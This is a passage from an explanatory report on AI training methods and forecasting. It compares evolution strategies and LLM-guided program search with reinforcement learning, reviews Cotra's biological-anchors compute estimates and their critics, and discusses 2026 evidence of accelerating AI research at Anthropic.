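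For billion-parameter models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies. Training ran at up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware could run the model without training it.

On one GPU, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. Given the same time, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Countdown to 35%, while GRPO reached 23%. It also did better than GRPO when both trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics.

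These models belonged to the RWKV family, which suits the method unusually well because its memory stays the same size as it processes text, leaving more room on the chip for extra copies. With Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025. GRPO did not fit in memory on this hardware. Gradient training with the usual optimiser, Adam, often needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 224 gigabytes for a model of this size, while running the model needs about 28 gigabytes. Developers with larger clusters split that memory across many chips, so the difference matters most to people with little hardware.

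In the small pretraining experiment described at the start, however, the run with about a million copies took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation run. A run with only two copies did much worse on the same data. Each copy returns only one score, which can be enough to adjust a pretrained model but is very little information for training a network that starts with random weights.

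Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the extra compute could be worthwhile when data is scarce. But their model was tiny, and nobody has shown that the approach works for a large one.

### Evolving programs with a language model

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't perturb any weights. Their basic loop goes like this:

1. A person writes a program that scores solutions, and a simple first solution.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
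3. A language model writes a new version.
4. The scoring program runs it and discards it if it fails.
5. Working programs join a database, which keeps several groups apart so that one early success doesn't take over.
6. The system returns to step 2.

Google DeepMind published FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. FunSearch found a short program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496.

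A run generated on the order of a million programs. The developers estimated that a run with an open 15-billion-parameter model would take two days on 15 GPUs and a few ordinary servers, and would cost $800 to $1,400. That is about a tenth of a cent per program. Most runs did not reach the record result, so the discovery cost more than a single run.

AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses stronger Gemini models, can edit whole files instead of one short function, and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, used 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

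DeepMind has not given a price for these runs, and the language model may not be the largest expense. DeepMind says it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single proposal, and at that rate a thousand tests would take 100,000 hours. That can still be worthwhile if many people use the result. One of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a faster piece of code cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

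Other teams have reduced the number of tests. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after about 150 proposals. But even a short search can be expensive if each test is long. Improving the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent over 80 rounds cost about $22,000, by its developers' estimate, because every new version had to attempt real software repairs.

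Gradient descent trained the language models that propose these changes, and better models seem to make much less search necessary. With better models, AlphaEvolve needed far fewer proposals than FunSearch, although its developers changed other parts of the system too.

### Training the model during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve store the programs they discover in a database. The model can use these programs while they are in its prompt, but they affect its weights only if someone trains it on them. Without that training, if someone deletes the database and starts again, the model is no better at the problem than before.

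Some recent systems train the model during the search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning while using it to evolve programs for one problem. It improved the best known bounds on two open problems, one of them the circle arrangement. The search worked better with training than with a frozen model. The trained model also made faster progress on problems it had not trained on, so at least some of what it learned applied beyond the original problem.

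In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) train an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters on a single problem. Their method gives extra weight to the best attempts, because a discovery requires only one excellent answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score. Each problem takes 50 updates of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts in all, and costs a few hundred dollars. On an Erdős problem about overlapping sets of numbers, the method found a slightly better bound than AlphaEvolve had.

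This is reinforcement learning by gradient descent, combined with an archive of earlier solutions to start from. DeepMind's AlphaProof did something similar when it trained on variations of each hard olympiad problem. These systems suggest reinforcement learning and evolutionary search work well together, at least when a program can score every attempt.

### When evolution is the cheaper choice

Evolution strategies are most likely to save money when memory or communication is the main limit. A university group with a few GPUs, for example, might be able to run a 14-billion-parameter model but not train it with Adam. Evolution strategies also suit models with rounded integer weights, which backpropagation handles poorly, and rewards that depend on several separate answers. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, raising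 its score from 0.29 to 1.02, where zero is chance. The best of three leading commercial models scored 0.95.

For ordinary mathematics on a well-equipped cluster, GRPO is still the better choice if first-attempt accuracy matters most. Evolution strategies are a poor choice for pretraining and when good demonstrations are available, because a score contains much less information than a demonstration. Published comparisons with reinforcement learning cover only models of up to a few billion parameters and fairly short answers. Longer attempts might favour evolution strategies, since the noise in their updates doesn't grow with length, but nobody has tested this on the long tasks that laboratories now use for training.

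Program search is cheaper than reinforcement learning when somebody wants one very good solution and can score partial progress. The $294,000 that DeepSeek spent turning its base model into R1 would pay for about 300 FunSearch runs at around $1,000 each. But R1 can attempt any number of new problems, while FunSearch needs a new search for each one. Training the skill into a model is therefore usually the better choice for a company that needs it millions of times.

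The loop helps less when candidates can't be given partial scores. A 500-point cap set is better than a 496-point one, but a proof with one bad step may be no closer to correct than one with ten. Capable models can also make the loop unnecessary, as nearly all of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt each. But training such a model costs far more than any of these searches.

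## What each view implies for forecasts of AI progress

Evolutionary methods take little enough compute to be practical today because they start from a pretrained model. Forecasters who think such a model can't lead to human-level AI have to estimate how much compute another kind of training would take, and these estimates differ by many powers of ten. A forecast of AI progress therefore includes a judgement about training methods, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

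Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, did spell it out. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when developers could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. She used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020, and gave each comparison a probability:

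| Comparison | What it assumes about training | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The model learns almost as efficiently as a growing child | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Feedback comes after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as few parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback takes years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Feedback comes after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
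| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Feedback comes after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as natural selection did | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that even the evolution estimate was too low. Cotra told Daniel Filan on his podcast that her overall estimate spanned about 22 powers of ten.

### Why longer tasks raise the estimate

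The horizon in the table is how much experience a trainer has to observe before it is clear which of two similar models is doing better. For a brain-sized network, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

training FLOP = F × H × n

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and n is the number of H-second stretches of experience that training needs. She assumed that n is about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters.

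One of her examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour. She gives it 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, which makes it larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's. Training it would take about 65 billion hour-long examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at the prices she assumed. If one second of play were enough to judge the model, training would cost less than $70,000.

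The typical horizon in each brain-sized row is about 1,000 times longer than in the one before, which accounts for most of the rise in the estimates.

The rows also roughly match positions in the current debate. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might take up most of the training compute. That would favour the short-horizon row, and it is close to Pachocki's view that a model's abilities come from pretraining. Training with one reward at the end of a year's work would belong in the long-horizon row.

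If Byrnes is right that a brain-like learning algorithm is possible, the lifetime row is the closest match. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. She multiplied this by 1,000 because existing systems needed far more data than people do, then gave less weight to amounts that companies could already afford. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need less compute than even the unadjusted figure.

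Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward its actions immediately if they know which ones lead to good results later. The model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or learn a skill on short tasks that carries over to long ones. Today's reasoning models depend heavily on chaining steps. A model that works on its own for a day therefore may not have trained on day-long tasks with one reward at the end.

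### The evolution anchor

Cotra's largest estimate is a rough count of all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons:

1. Most animals through evolutionary history were tiny, so she treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a small worm with a few thousand connections between its neurons.
2. A nematode's nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second.
3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
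4. Animals have had neurons for somewhere between 600 million and a billion years, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.
5. Multiplying 10²⁵ by 10¹⁶ gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Large brains hardly change the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP each per second would perform about as much computation per second as all the nematodes, but there have been that many people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

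Developers don't publish how much compute they use to train their largest models, but a rough outside guess for the largest training runs of 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP. That equals about 100 seconds of evolution in Cotra's calculation, and matching all of it would take 100 trillion such runs.

She gave this anchor only 10% weight and used it mainly as a loose upper limit. She thought there was a 90% chance that this much computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. One reason was that AI had already done much better than the comparison suggests. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to less than a second of evolution. If artificial training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

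Developers could also avoid some of evolution's waste. The number of animals alive depends on how many the environment can feed, whether or not an efficient search would need that many. Survival is a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood.

### Disagreements about the evolution estimate

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the main criticisms. Several critics objected that Cotra counts the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their bodies and environment, including food and predators.

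How much compute the simulated environment adds depends on how detailed it is. Nuño Sempere's lowest estimate is for a world about as detailed as the video game Minecraft. Running it for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP. At the other extreme, simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to find the simplest world that could produce intelligence and how much compute it would need, without much success.

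Ahuja and Schmidt had more success with an approach based on energy. The sunlight that reached the Earth during evolution limits how much computation evolution could have performed. Ege Erdil had calculated this limit as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, assuming that living things compute with the least energy that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. When they used the energy consumption of the whole body, they got 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both results are slightly below Cotra's estimate, although she used a completely different method.

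This makes 10⁴¹ more believable as an estimate of the computation evolution used, but it doesn't show how much a developer would need to repeat the result. We could only be asking the question on a planet where intelligent life evolved, so its evolution here may have been lucky, and a typical attempt might fail. Erdil thought this could raise the estimate by up to a factor of a million.

Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. Evolution selected genomes that build brains able to learn, and each animal then had to learn almost everything from scratch. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes more than a billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Before humans developed culture, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died.

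AI developers use gradient descent to train the model itself, and they keep the result. They also run an outer search when they experiment with different designs. This search and their other research can together take about ten times as much compute as the final training runs, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, but not a billion times as much.

Pope's argument is a strong reason not to use 10⁴¹ as a forecast. It is weaker against the view that AI still needs a better learning rule, because evolution did search for learning rules. But researchers can look for one by studying the brain or running experiments, without recreating the history of animal life.

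The researchers who favour open-ended search don't propose to recreate evolution either, and their recent systems start from trained language models. If such methods are necessary, the extra compute could still be tiny compared with the evolution anchor. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, would have cut the anchor's weight to 3% because he considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient.

### How Cotra's forecast has done

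Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that most of it had held up well, but that the date was wrong because of one number.

Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a given result, making training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated that efficiency had tripled each year. Cotra based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, where much of the easy progress had already happened, and adjusted it downwards. She warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the forecast.

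The combined effect of more compute and better algorithms grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the factor of 3.6 that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of her model, had expected. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander thinks the choice of anchor mattered little, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. Keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days barely changes the forecast. This is true of Cotra's average, but the choice matters a great deal to someone who accepts only one anchor.

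To see how much, suppose the largest run of 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms have become three times more efficient every year since 2020. The run would then be worth about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. The table shows how many more years it would take to reach each estimate at the two growth rates:

| Estimate | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³¹ | 2 years | 1 year |
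| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 8 years | 4 to 5 years |
| Long horizon, 10³⁸ | 15 years | 8 years |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 20 years | 11 years |

These are not predictions, because spending can't keep growing at recent rates for a decade, and the tripling in efficiency comes from ordinary training and may not apply to simulated animals. But they show that people who accept the same growth rate can still reach forecasts ten years apart if they disagree about training methods.

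### Forecasts about reinforcement learning

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that growth in compute for reasoning training would slow. If that compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would catch up with the total compute used to train the largest models, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

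Tenfold growth every four months produces a 1,000-fold increase in one year, while fourfold growth a year takes about five years to produce the same increase.

Ord went further in October 2025 and predicted that reinforcement learning would stop yielding gains from small amounts of extra compute after another tenfold scale-up. He thought longer thinking would then be the main use for extra compute, and that developers might have lost the ability to "effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". He also assumed that progress from scaling pretraining had already stalled.

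Cotra and Denain's later figures count against that last assumption, because they show OpenAI's pretraining loss falling much faster in 2026 than in previous years. The other predictions are harder to judge because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's argument about budgets is largely arithmetic, and no public evidence contradicts it. But AI progress did not slow when growth in one kind of compute did.

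### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of progress in 2026 comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining development at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, figures on compute and staffing, and test results for released and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

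Scores on Anthropic's combined index of abilities grew an estimated 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that the company made about two years' progress, at the historical rate, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

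The result surprised some experienced forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders could easily miss the acceleration, because Anthropic's public models alone were also consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer.

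The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

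Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is right, the company's models improved only about twice as fast, so most of the extra productivity did not lead to faster progress on the index.

None of this shows how much reinforcement learning contributed. The index measures finished models, so better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and longer thinking can all raise it. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration doesn't separate these causes either, because an AI system that helps with research could improve pretraining, write more tasks for reinforcement learning, or fix a bug that affects both.

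Ord could be right that reinforcement learning scales badly, even though progress sped up. Better algorithms may have produced larger gains from each unit of compute, or the gains may have come mostly from pretraining. To test his claim, a developer would have to publish results for one base model trained with several different amounts of reinforcement learning, including amounts well above those used in 2025.

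The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now also forecasts earlier dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The group's next update moved the dates slightly closer again. Mowshowitz says METR's report then led many people to move their own forecasts earlier.

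The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. The group says later changes improved both the modelling and the evidence. A trend in task length reflects the combined effect of all the stages of training, so it can't show which stage is responsible for the improvement. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that the current mix of stages, including whatever developers add to it, will keep working.

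### What to watch for by the end of 2028

The researchers in this debate have rarely published forecasts of the same events, so most of these predictions are inferences from their arguments.

Byrnes should expect language models to struggle once progress depends on long chains of new concepts that no program can check. They might keep proving theorems and writing code, but he should not expect them to found a new science and then build on it for months without people correcting them. If a model did this in a field without anything like a proof checker, it would be strong evidence against his argument. He also allows for a sudden advance from a new learning algorithm that needs little compute, which forecasts based on training budgets would miss.

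If Silver is right, an agent that starts without human text or examples should become superhuman at something useful outside games and other activities with exact rules. Text-trained agents that learn from experience wouldn't be enough to support his view, since people who favour pretraining expect them too. Patel's view is easier to test by looking at spending. If each new professional skill needs its own experts, developers should have to keep buying data as they add skills. If models became competent at many new jobs while that spending fell, that would count against his view.

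Supporters of open-ended search should expect systems that keep a varied archive and change their own goals to outperform others over long runs. With the same language model and compute, a system that always pursues one score should stop improving sooner. A useful test would let the system choose its own tasks. If ordinary agents do equally well after thousands of rounds, there would be little reason to maintain the extra variety.

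People who think prediction plus reinforcement is enough should expect current methods to automate most programming and a large part of AI research by about 2028, without a new kind of learning algorithm. The AI Futures Project's mid-2028 forecast for automated coding is a fairly clear test. A delay of a year or two wouldn't refute the view, because experiments could become a bottleneck even if the models were capable enough. A long plateau despite better pretraining, more tasks and more compute would be much harder to reconcile with it.

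Pachocki's view implies that new abilities should continue to appear as pretraining loss improves, with the next ones arriving at the loss of 0.68 to 0.70 he has named. If reinforcement learning creates abilities, models should also gain new ones from more reinforcement learning on the same base model. Ord predicts that such gains will become very expensive and will mostly be limited to tasks similar to those that developers reward. Training one base model with ten times more reinforcement learning, then testing it on unrelated tasks, would help distinguish these predictions.
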